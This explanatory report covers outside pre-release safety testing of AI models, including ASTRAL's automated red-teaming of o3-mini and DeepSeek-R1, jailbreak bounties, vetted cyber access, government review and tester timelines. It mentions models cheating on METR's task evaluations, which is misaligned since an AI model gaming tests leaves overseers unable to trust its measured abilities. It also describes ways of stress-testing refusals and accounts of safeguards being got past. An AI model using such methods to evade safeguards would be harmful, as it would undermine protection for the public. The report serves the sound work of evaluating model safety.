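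OpenAI's general rules have become stricter. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI barred customers from bypassing "safety mitigations", a ban it had not spelled out in the 2023 contract. By October 3, 2025, its *Usage policies* banned "unsolicited safety testing", and the rule against circumventing safeguards no longer had the research exception. Both bans remain in the version that took effect on November 20, 2026. That version allows research and model evaluation within its limits on training other models, and OpenAI may grant exceptions to approved partners.

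It is unclear how strictly OpenAI enforces the ban, or how it fits with the company's separate safe harbor. But the ban makes rejection from an open call more serious. In early 2025, a rejected applicant could wait a few weeks for the public model and run the same attack under the research exception. Someone who tries that now could lose their account.

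## What did the accepted researchers find?

Arrieta and colleagues, from Mondragon University and the University of Seville, are the only testers known to have published results from the open call. They sent 10,080 prompts to a beta version of o3-mini and confirmed 87 of its answers as unsafe. They concluded that o3-mini seemed safer than OpenAI's earlier models, which is probably right. But OpenAI's API blocked nearly half of the prompts, so the test covered less of the model's behavior than the number of prompts suggests.

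### How ASTRAL works

The team's existing test software, ASTRAL, came from Trust4AI, a project by the two universities to develop automatic ways to test language models. Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025) explain in *ASTRAL* that they built the software because fixed lists of test prompts go out of date. In one safety dataset, only one of 839 entries about drugs mentioned fentanyl. Developers may also train new models on published lists, which makes the lists unreliable as tests.

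ASTRAL generates fresh prompts instead. Each one starts from a combination of three features:

- a category of harm, of which there are 14, including animal abuse, financial crime, self-harm and terrorism
- a writing style: slang, an uncommon dialect, technical language, role-play, misspellings or a question
- a persuasion technique: citing evidence, an expert or an authority, stating something false, or appealing to logic

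The tool passes the combination to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, along with three examples of the chosen style and three of the technique to imitate. For each category, GPT-3.5 can also look up 20 example prompts that have already drawn unsafe answers from it. The fullest version of ASTRAL lets it search recent news too, so a prompt about politics may refer to that week's events.

ASTRAL then sends the prompt to the model under test and uses GPT-3.5 again to judge the answer. GPT-3.5 labels the answer safe, unsafe or unknown and gives a reason. A refusal counts as safe. ASTRAL gives GPT-3.5 only the answer, not the prompt, and tells it to ignore whether the information is correct.

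The tool, ASTRAL, had done well on older models. Ugarte and colleagues tried three versions of it on seven models and compared them with an existing dataset of the same size. On five of the models, at least two versions drew more than twice as many unsafe answers as the dataset did. Role-play and technical language worked best, while the choice of persuasion technique made little difference.

### From 420 combinations to 10,080 prompts

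Six styles, five techniques and 14 categories of harm make 420 combinations. The team had generated its first set of prompts in November 2024 for the original ASTRAL paper, using each of the tool's three versions to produce three prompts per combination, or 3,780 in total. In January 2025, the team used the fullest version to generate another 15 per combination, or 6,300. The two sets contain 10,080 prompts, with 720 in each category.

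Before testing, the team had to repair ASTRAL because OpenAI had retired the API version the tool relied on. The team also had to handle errors that o3-mini's API returned for many of the prompts. It began running the November prompts on January 21 and the new ones on January 24, and finished on January 29. The researchers then read every answer that the judge had marked unsafe or unknown.

| Prompts | Sent | Blocked by the API | Marked unsafe or unknown by the judge | Confirmed unsafe |
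|---|---|---|---|---|
| November, basic version | 1,260 | 707 | 21 | 8 |
| November, with style and persuasion examples | 1,260 | 762 | 11 | 9 |
| November, with those examples and news search | 1,260 | 565 | 24 | 15 |
| January, with those examples and news search | 6,300 | 2,457 | 95 | 55 |
| Total | 10,080 | 4,491 | 151 | 87 |

Of the 87 unsafe answers, 33 were about politics and other controversial topics, 14 about animal abuse, and 13 about terrorism and organized crime. Arrieta and colleagues rank terrorism second, which is true of the January prompts but not of the two sets combined. Most of the unsafe answers about animal abuse came from the November prompts. The team confirmed no unsafe answers about self-harm.

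Of the 33 unsafe political answers, 29 came from the January prompts, many of which mentioned Donald Trump's pardons of people convicted over the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. The researchers suspect that recent controversies make the model more likely to give unsafe answers. The results offer some support for this. In November, the same version of ASTRAL drew two unsafe political answers from 90 prompts, and at January's rate it would have drawn about six. But with numbers this small, chance could explain the difference.

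How dangerous these answers were is also debatable. The judge objected to some of them because they could "undermine the rule of law, shake public trust in governance" and deepen political division, which an answer can do without helping anyone commit a crime. The 13 answers on terrorism are potentially more serious, but the published totals don't separate answers with usable instructions from those that were merely in bad taste.

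### The blocked prompts

The API returned an error citing a policy violation for 4,491 prompts, apparently because of a filter. The researchers counted these as safe results because the user received nothing harmful.

The failure rate is 0.86% (87 of 10,080) if all the prompts count, and about 1.6% (87 of 5,589) if the blocked ones are excluded.

The lower figure measures OpenAI's filter and model together, as someone using the beta through the API would have experienced them. The higher figure, 1.6%, is closer to the model's own behavior, but it isn't the model's failure rate over all 10,080 prompts, because the filter blocked some of them before they reached the model. If the filter mostly removed blatant requests that o3-mini would have refused anyway, the model's rate over the full set would be lower than 1.6%. If it mostly removed the requests most likely to succeed, the rate would be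 higher. Finding the model's own rate would have required a test without the filter.

This matters for safety because filters and models fail in different ways. If someone rewords a request until it gets through the filter, only the model's training is left to stop it. A developer can also change or remove a filter without touching the model. The researchers asked whether the block they ran into would remain after launch, but OpenAI's system card for o3-mini doesn't mention that block. It does mention using moderation models for "the most egregious content".

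Some of ASTRAL's prompts were harmless, which also inflates the denominator. One sample prompt in the original paper is about how communities could do more to prevent cruelty to animals. Any sensible answer is safe, so the prompt doesn't test whether the model refuses dangerous requests. Leaving such prompts out would raise both rates, though the researchers don't estimate how many there were.

### Was o3-mini safer than earlier models?

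The team could compare o3-mini with several older models because it had already run the November prompts on them. Nobody had checked the older models' answers by hand, so the fair comparison uses the judge's unconfirmed counts for all the models. Out of 3,780 prompts, the judge marked 49 of o3-mini's answers as unsafe. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, had the next fewest with 95, while GPT-4 had 166, GPT-4o had 215 and GPT-3.5 had 752.

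GPT-3.5 did poorly partly because ASTRAL's examples were prompts that had already worked on it. The filter is again the bigger problem, because it blocked 2,034 of the November prompts for o3-mini and none for the older models.

Of the 1,746 answers o3-mini gave, the judge marked 49 (2.8%) as unsafe. If the blocked prompts had led to unsafe answers at the same rate, there would have been about 57 more, for a total of 106. That is well below GPT-4's 166 but above Llama 2's 95. On this rough estimate, the claim that o3-mini was safer than OpenAI's older models holds up fairly well, but the claim that it was the safest model the team had tested may depend entirely on the filter.

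The team used the same November prompts for every model, so it could have made a better comparison by counting the older models' failures on only the 1,746 prompts that reached o3-mini.

o3-mini also did better than GPT-4o in other tests in the system card. On a set of difficult harmful requests, OpenAI found that o3-mini avoided unsafe answers 90% of the time and GPT-4o 80%. When OpenAI had red teamers compare answers from unnamed models side by side, they judged o3-mini's safer than GPT-4o's in 73% of matchups, and outside raters put the figure at 82%. On the difficult requests, though, o3-mini did slightly worse than o1-mini, which scored 93%. The Spanish team couldn't have noticed this because it had no results for o1-mini.

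### How reliable is the count?

The team used GPT-3.5 as the judge, although it was an old model by January 2025, because it had been more accurate than newer models in a test. Ugarte and colleagues had given several models 706 answers that people had already labeled, half of them unsafe, and repeated the trial 20 times. GPT-3.5 was right 93% of the time, compared with 86% for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer models did worse mainly because they let more unsafe answers through. Llama Guard, a model built specifically to detect unsafe content, missed 64% of the unsafe answers.

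GPT-3.5 still missed about 9% of the unsafe answers in that trial. The researchers did not check the o3-mini answers it marked safe, of which there were 5,438, excluding blocked prompts. If it missed the same share of o3-mini's unsafe answers, there would be about nine more among them. The real number could be much higher, because every answer in the trial came from GPT-3.5, and o3-mini's unsafe answers tended to be less obvious.

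Reading a random sample of 300 answers would have helped. If none had been unsafe, the researchers could have been about 95% confident that the true share of unsafe answers was below 1%, or fewer than 55 answers. That margin is wide compared with a total of 87, but reading the sample would have taken perhaps a day or two.

The researchers also found that 43 of the 122 answers the judge had marked unsafe were safe, and that 8 of the 29 it had marked unknown were unsafe.

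The researchers' own judgments were open to dispute too. In one case, o3-mini gave arguments for civilians using firearms. The researchers note that people in Spain are generally skeptical of this, while people in some other countries consider it normal. Three of the researchers discussed the borderline cases until they agreed. This is a reasonable procedure, but all three work at Spanish universities, and a team in Texas might have reached a different total.

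The test also didn't measure whether a model refuses harmless questions, so a useless model that refused everything would get a perfect score from ASTRAL. Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it for later work. OpenAI did test for it, using harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. o3-mini answered 88% of them properly, the same as GPT-4o but below o1-mini's 95%.

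### What the test could not detect

ASTRAL tests whether a model refuses familiar kinds of harmful request, although OpenAI had hoped for help with emerging risks. It sends each request once, in a single message, whereas a real attacker could repeat a request that failed or work toward it over a long conversation. The prompts were also in English, though the team hopes to add other languages.

Above all, the test could not show whether o3-mini's stronger reasoning made it more useful to someone dangerous. Testing that requires a version that doesn't refuse requests. OpenAI gave seven biology experts a week with a version trained to answer every request, and asked them to work through detailed questions about creating biological threats. All seven found it significantly more useful than the internet alone, although it sometimes made things up. OpenAI rated the model a medium risk for chemical,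 biological, radiological and nuclear threats, partly based on tests like this one.

The Spanish team's result is therefore useful mainly as an outside check on o3-mini's refusals. OpenAI had already tested them, but a company's claim that its model refuses harmful requests is more believable when outsiders get similar results with their own prompts.

### The comparison with DeepSeek-R1

The team soon produced a second report, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025). DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, and it attracted wide attention because it seemed to rival the best American models at a lower cost. The team compared the two models on the 1,260 November prompts that drew on recent news, and confirmed 151 unsafe answers from DeepSeek-R1 (12%) and 15 from o3-mini (1.2%).

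This comparison used the beta version of o3-mini, though the introduction could suggest otherwise because it mentions that OpenAI had recently released the model. The methods section describes a beta that OpenAI provided through its early access program, with tests starting on January 21. Every o3-mini figure also matches the corresponding row of the first report, so the team evidently reused its earlier results and ran new tests only on DeepSeek-R1, starting on January 28.

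The researchers ran a version of DeepSeek's R1 with 70 billion parameters on their own server because the full model was too big for their equipment. No filter screened the prompts sent to it, whereas OpenAI's API blocked 565 of the 1,260 prompts sent to o3-mini.

Even so, the filter probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Excluding the blocked prompts, o3-mini's rate of unsafe answers rises to 15 out of 695, or 2.2%. To match DeepSeek-R1's total, o3-mini would have had to answer 136 of the 565 blocked prompts unsafely. That is 24%, more than ten times its rate on the prompts that got through. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had also received these prompts without the filter. The judge marked 59 of GPT-4's answers and 79 of GPT-4o's as unsafe, compared with 161 of DeepSeek-R1's.

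DeepSeek-R1's unsafe answers were also worse. Arrieta and colleagues found most of them easy to classify, and many gave far too much detail. The researchers confirmed 148 of the 161 DeepSeek-R1 answers that the judge had marked unsafe, but only 13 of the 20 from o3-mini. DeepSeek-R1 did worst on financial crime and theft, followed by violence.

This may have been the more useful of the two reports for the public. Millions of people were deciding whether to use DeepSeek's model, and the team could compare it with a leading American rival almost immediately because it already had the rival's results from early access. The researchers called their findings preliminary and promised a larger study.

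### Other results, and OpenAI's response

Trust4AI's *Publications* page lists both o3-mini reports, the ASTRAL paper, and a 2025 study of AI models from Spanish and Basque perspectives. No other group is known to have published work crediting the open call. The research lab Transluce published findings on a pre-release version of o3, but it isn't clear whether Transluce got the model through the call.

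Testers may have done more work than this suggests. Some may have reported to OpenAI privately or abandoned their projects. Others may have published after the launch without mentioning their early access.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI acted on the Spanish team's findings. The researchers suggested that the company pay particular attention to politics, terrorism, animal abuse, and drugs and weapons. Neither report mentions a reply. OpenAI made small improvements to o3-mini between the near-final version and the release, but the system card doesn't link them to any outside test.

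OpenAI has described in some detail how it responded to other outsiders. Before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone can download, it asked outside assessors to review how it estimated the worst harm someone could do by retraining them. OpenAI changed its method as a result, and published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. Its November 2025 account of external testing describes this review but doesn't mention the open call.

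## Have developers made similar calls since?

OpenAI does not appear to have repeated its December 2024 open call for any later model. It still listed applications as closed in July 2026, and no second round has become public since. OpenAI says its Red Teaming Network is also closed to new applicants. The company may have privately invited some earlier testers back, which outsiders probably wouldn't notice, but that would be closer to recruiting red teamers than to an open call.

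Anthropic doesn't seem to have run an open call either, though it gave some researchers early access before OpenAI did. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes a program for research on safety and AI's effects on society. The program has let selected researchers use Claude since 2022, before the model went on sale.

Google has asked the public to apply for early access, but not for safety testing. Android Authority's *Want Gemini features before everyone else?* describes a program that gives "power users" unreleased features of the Gemini app in exchange for feedback. In February 2026, Google also let researchers, engineers and businesses apply to use Deep Think, a reasoning mode for scientific work, through its API (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands Gemini Deep Think for research, APIs*). Subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could already use Deep Think in the Gemini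 app. To test Gemini 3 for safety, Google DeepMind (2025) worked with outside experts it had chosen, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode.

It is unclear whether Meta, Microsoft or xAI has ever run an open call. OpenAI took applications for only three weeks, and a call that short from another company would be easy to miss.

OpenAI's 2024 call let researchers choose what to test an unreleased model for. Since then, developers have mostly offered either early access or that freedom, but not both. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which OpenAI (2026) announced in April, offers the freedom. Fellows work on a safety question from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, with a stipend, computing power and a mentor at the company. They must produce substantial work, such as a paper or a dataset. OpenAI puts research ability ahead of credentials, which should help applicants with few publications.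 But it does not promise fellows unreleased models, and it rules out access to its internal systems. It also gave itself up to 83 days after the deadline to choose the fellows, almost twice the time between the opening of the 2024 call and the release of o3-mini.

### Bounties for breaking safeguards

Anthropic's bug bounties have offered early access to safeguards rather than to models. In August 2024, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* invited applications from people with experience in AI security or a record of finding jailbreaks. Anthropic would choose whom to admit and pay up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards across many topics. The company was most concerned about weapons and cyberattacks.

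The safeguards were a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous content. They guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was already public. Anthropic counted 183 active participants, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the challenge over two months. That averages about 16 hours each, within the range OpenAI's outside experts spent on GPT-4. Far more people took part than are known to have tested o3-mini through the open call.

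Anthropic (2025) ran a second round the following May, with an updated version of the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It raised the top reward to $25,000 and let newcomers apply alongside first-round participants. Afterward, Anthropic moved the participants to a new bounty on Claude Opus 4.

A third case is closer to pre-release testing. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that outsiders in a bug bounty had spent over 1,000 hours on the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Much of that work must have happened before the launch. Anthropic didn't explain in its launch post who took part, what they could earn, or whether they attacked Fable 5 itself or the same classifiers on an older model.

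OpenAI's biology bounties have a similar aim, but the first two covered models that were already in use. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) opened in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent. Testers had to find one prompt that would make the model answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set the same challenge in September. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and limited testing to Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding app. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private program, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the main reward.

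| Bounty | Who could apply | Was the model already public? | Top reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Experienced AI security researchers and people with proven skill at jailbreaking | Yes, but the safeguards were not | $15,000 | None stated in the announcement |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Earlier participants and new applicants with similar skills | Yes, but the safeguards were not | $25,000 | None stated in the announcement |
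| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | People with experience in red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk | Yes | $25,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, September 2025 | The same | Yes | $25,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | A list of trusted biology testers, plus new applicants | Not stated | $25,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 onward, July 2026 | Anyone, on a rolling basis, subject to selection | Not stated; a limited preview began on June 26 | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |

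These bounties pay well only for success. $25,000 would buy 250 hours of work at the $100 an hour that many of GPT-4's testers earned. But OpenAI reserved that sum for the first person to clear every question, and any payment for partial success was at its discretion. Someone who worked for two weeks and failed might get nothing, even though a serious failed attempt is useful evidence that a safeguard works.

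The non-disclosure agreements for the first three OpenAI bounties cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It makes sense to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but the agreements are broad enough to cover failed attempts too, so a tester probably couldn't publish what they had tried and how well the safeguards worked. Arrieta and colleagues, by contrast, could publish their o3-mini results, good and bad.

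Anthropic's rules for jailbreaks are less clear. As of May 2026, its general bounty policy supports researchers' right to publish security flaws but asks them to wait for the company's written confirmation. The policy includes a safe harbor but makes Anthropic the sole judge of good faith, which Longpre and colleagues had hoped to avoid. The program doesn't cover jailbreaks, which Anthropic asks people to report by email. Researchers who do so may not have the same legal protection.

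Developers choose the question for even the most generous of these bounties, so a researcher would not win $50,000 for finding that a model deceives its users.

### Giving defenders a stronger model

In 2026, developers expanded vetted access, which opens a restricted model or ability to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" might be repairing a product or preparing to break into it. Because the wording is the same in both cases, a filter that stops attackers also hinders honest work, so OpenAI chose to check the person making the request. It also committed $10 million in API credits to people defending computer systems.

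That was in February. OpenAI launched a larger cybersecurity program, Daybreak, in May and added two tiers in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). Daybreak Blue is for everyday defense, such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for more aggressive work, such as attacking an organization's own systems to find their weaknesses. Approved users get fewer refusals, though some safeguards stay on.

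OpenAI applied tighter limits to GPT-6 Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one evaluation, it found two such flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI therefore planned to give Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of "alpha testers" before extending them to Daybreak Blue.

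OpenAI gave some organizations early access to its Astra model mainly so they could protect their own systems, rather than to have them test it. According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), these organizations were responsible for protecting critical infrastructure and included the US government and companies from OpenAI's trusted access program. OpenAI declined to name them. It planned to learn from how Astra performed for them before widening access.

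Daybreak organizations also got the general version of Astra first, on September 3, with paying ChatGPT users and API developers due to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI accepted that the limits would hurt some defenders and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

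Individuals were still at a disadvantage in late November. OpenAI let them apply for Daybreak Blue, but the standard safeguards applied when they used Astra unless they belonged to an organization approved for Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra required Red approval, which only businesses could apply for. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, required another approval in addition to Red.

Access for biologists depends on institutions too. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions a less restricted service, though it still blocks help with weapons. Only institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI can apply, and they must request the application through their account representative. OpenAI considers their biosafety controls and intended use.

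Anthropic has built a similar system around its Mythos models, which are especially good at finding software flaws. In April 2026, it began Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that maintain critical software. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that Anthropic had added 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including power and water companies. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. By the release of *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams could apply through a Cyber Verification Program.

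So developers choose vetted users mostly for what those users have to protect. A water company might use Mythos to find security flaws in its software before a criminal does. A safety researcher would want to know whether Mythos could help that criminal, or whether it might attack the company without anyone asking it to. The water company's engineers could find the answer by accident, but they have no particular reason to look for it or publish it.

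Vetted users often have the kind of model a safety researcher needs. The Decoder reported that OpenAI considered GPT-5.5-Cyber less restrictive than the standard GPT-5.5, but no smarter. Arrieta and colleagues could have learned much more about o3-mini from a less restricted version. However, OpenAI still bans Daybreak users from unsolicited safety testing. An approved user may use the model to attack their own company's network, but apparently needs OpenAI's agreement before testing the model's safeguards.

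Limited access also makes a developer's claims harder to check. Gizmodo complained that organizations outside Glasswing would find it extremely hard to evaluate Mythos Preview. Aisle, a security company, did a partial check by giving several small open-source models the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had highlighted in its announcement, and the models found the same ones. That casts some doubt on how exceptional those examples were. But Aisle could test only the examples Anthropic had chosen to publish, so its check doesn't show what else Mythos could do.

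### The government's share of early access

The US government has meanwhile gained early access to nearly all leading American models. OpenAI and Anthropic already let CAISI, the government's testing institute, test their models before release. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* cited a New York Times report that Meta was the only holdout.

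President Trump then signed an executive order on June 2. Malay Mail (2026) reported that an earlier draft had stalled over disagreements inside the White House. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, describes a voluntary framework that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials were still working out the details later that month, when the government intervened in two launches.

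In the first case, Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version for a small group of defenders that had fewer safeguards. The government learned that researchers at Amazon had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. On June 12, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

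Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the Amazon finding was minor because several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Alex Stamos, a Stanford cybersecurity expert who reviewed an analysis of the research, told reporters he had found no risks beyond those posed by other public models. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more harmless coding work. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30.

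On June 26, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers at the government's request. O'Brien reports that the Trump administration had to approve the customers, while OpenAI's milder account, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access*, is that it had shared its partners' names with officials. OpenAI accepted the limits as a short-term step but said that such a process shouldn't become the norm. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that political appointees were deciding company by company who could use the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

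Anthropic responded to its own dispute by promising the government expanded early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to work beside the government's testers and to set aside computing power for them. As far as is known, volunteers in the 2024 open call got none of this help.

### What is left for independent applicants

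All this leaves independent researchers less room to test models before release. More money is available to people who can break a safeguard the developer has chosen, and individual defenders can now apply for more permissive versions of some public models. But early access goes mainly to governments, partner evaluators and large organizations with systems to protect. No known program now lets researchers the developer doesn't know test their own safety question on an unreleased model, as Arrieta and colleagues did in January 2025.

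The only team known to have published results from the 2024 call works in Spain, so under the export controls of June 2026 its members could not have used Fable 5 unless they were American. The controls lasted only 18 days, but a developer planning an open call now has to consider that foreign testers might lose access halfway through a study. The easiest precaution would be to admit only Americans, but that would rule out the Spanish team.

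Accidents are another reason for developers to be cautious. OpenAI announced a review of its approach to third-party evaluation after models reached the public internet from an outside tester's misconfigured environment. Stricter rules for containing models would be reasonable, but a specialist firm could probably meet them more easily than a small university team.

Still, the executive order doesn't seem to prevent an open call, and a government review could make one easier to schedule. While a developer waits up to 30 days for officials to finish, volunteers could test the nearly final model. In June, OpenAI gave its restricted preview to customers rather than volunteers.

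Vetted access has also made it easier to screen strangers. OpenAI now has a process for verifying individuals who apply to Daybreak Blue. It tells applicants that it considers their identity, the risks, their intended use and what they could contribute to cybersecurity. It could run much the same checks on people who want to test a model for dangers.

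## How long do outside testers get, and how long do they need?

Most outside evaluators whose schedules are public had between three working days and three weeks with a model before its release. Two sets of guidelines, one of them the European Union's, suggest at least 20 business days, or about four weeks. How long a tester needs depends mostly on whether the test already exists. A team with finished software can test a new model and report back within a week or two, but studying a new question also requires designing a test and finding out whether it works.

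### Where the time goes

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes an unusually detailed schedule. SecureBio received OpenAI's model on Monday, October 26, and delivered preliminary findings that Friday, after five working days of testing. OpenAI supplied updated versions a week later, though SecureBio could presumably keep testing the earlier versions in the meantime. SecureBio turned in its final report on November 13, four days before the public release, and published a summary on December 2.

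A tester first has to get the model running. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that testers often share a single connection to the model and quickly hit its usage cap. A partner evaluator has usually signed a contract and connected its software for an earlier model, while a newcomer has to do both for the first time, perhaps with nobody at the company to ask. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint a liaison for outside testers and use standard terms to reduce time spent negotiating.

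The tester then adapts its tools. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Arrieta and colleagues had to repair their own software before they could test o3-mini. Some testers also need harder tests, because the newest models get nearly everything right on the old ones. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a tougher cybersecurity test built on unpublished software flaws. Canal said the company would have to buy information about those flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, to build the test responsibly. A tester can do this work before access begins, but only with money and a good guess about what the model will be able to do.

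Elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, is easy to cut short because it has no obvious end point. When METR tested several DeepSeek and Qwen models, it spent roughly one workday per model on elicitation, less than it had spent on some earlier models. It warned that a different scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and act step by step) might have produced much better results. OpenAI reports that METR ran "quick experiments" on GPT-4.5 with a scaffold designed for o1. An independent applicant is probably slowest at this stage, because they have never worked with the developer's previous models before launch or heard which methods its staff use.

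Running the tests takes computing time, and a careful tester runs each one repeatedly. SecureBio ran each of its GPT-5 evaluations ten times. People also need time to check the results, and they need more as models learn to cheat. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks about 11 hours long if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours long if it counted as success. Someone had to find the cheating before either estimate was of much use.

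If the tester finds a fault, the developer needs time to fix it and the tester needs time to check the fix. During a two-week test of GPT-5, two outside groups reported 47 ways in which text planted by an attacker might hijack ChatGPT, according to OpenAI (2025). OpenAI judged ten of them notable, fixed some before the release and left others for later. The second test is the easiest step to skip when a launch date is close. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards after OpenAI had changed them.

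Writing up the results is the one stage where an independent applicant may be faster than METR, which has to wait for OpenAI to review its reports. Arrieta and colleagues dated their report the day they finished testing.

### What is publicly known

Most of the figures in the table below come from system cards and evaluators' reports. Several were taken from miclchen's list, which Claude Opus 4.6 compiled from those documents and miclchen spot-checked and corrected. Some accounts omit how long testers had. In June 2026, METR listed everything OpenAI had given it for GPT-5.6 Sol except the number of days. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks on the model, but not how long this took.

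| Tester and model | Model released | Disclosed time | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 6 days, September 3 to 9 | Access until testing ended | miclchen, quoting METR |
| Arrieta and colleagues, o3-mini | January 31, 2025 | 9 days, January 21 to 29 | Test runs | Their report |
| METR, GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint | OpenAI |
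| METR, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About a week | Most of the work | miclchen, quoting METR |
| METR, o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | 15 days, or "three weeks" | Work | OpenAI; METR, quoted by miclchen |
| METR, GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 3 weeks | Work; access began July 10 | miclchen, quoting METR |
| UK institute, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | Less than a week | Access, from September 22 | Charnock and colleagues; miclchen |
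| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 weeks | Work | miclchen, quoting METR |
| UK institute, Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24, 2025 | 8 days, from November 13 | Testing | miclchen, quoting Anthropic |
| UK institute, Claude Opus 4.6 | February 5, 2026 | 3 working days | Testing | miclchen, citing Anthropic |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days, April 2 to 9 | Testing of two checkpoints | miclchen, quoting OpenAI |
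| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 (limited preview) | Not stated | | METR |
| Gray Swan, GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | Not stated | | OpenAI |
| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | November 17, 2026 | 19 days, October 26 to November 13 | First access to final report | SecureBio |

The two figures for o3 may describe the same period, since 15 working days make three weeks. The British institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 and eight days with Opus 4.5, but those eight days probably included a weekend, so the gap may be slightly smaller than it looks.

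Access can also last much longer than the testing. The American institute, CAISI, had access to Claude Opus 4.5 for one week and spent at least two or three days of it red teaming. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch, but indicated that it had less time than that for testing. It gave no formal assessment of the model because it expected the experiments it needed to take a long time to develop.

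The number of testers matters as well as the number of days, but few of these sources report it. OpenAI reports that more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, an average of about 12 hours each. Five people working full time for two weeks would put in only 400 hours, but they might learn more about a difficult question than a much larger group working briefly, because they could use the first week's results to plan the second.

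The missing windows could be shorter or longer than those in the table. A developer may prefer to publish a generous window, while an evaluator who gets very little time has a reason to warn readers about it. In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios didn't name the models, so the table may not include these cases.

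### The Financial Times report

The best-known complaint about testing time appeared in the Financial Times on April 11, 2025, five days before o3's release. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside testing groups just days to evaluate new models. Its eight sources, who considered several months normal, were OpenAI employees or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week. One who was testing a model at the time said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

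The newspaper's main comparison was with GPT-4, which had six months of testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that sources blamed competition with Meta, Google and xAI. They also said OpenAI had run its most demanding tests only on older, less capable models. These tests involve fine-tuning a model to see how much it could help with, for example, a biological weapon, and require special data and outside experts.

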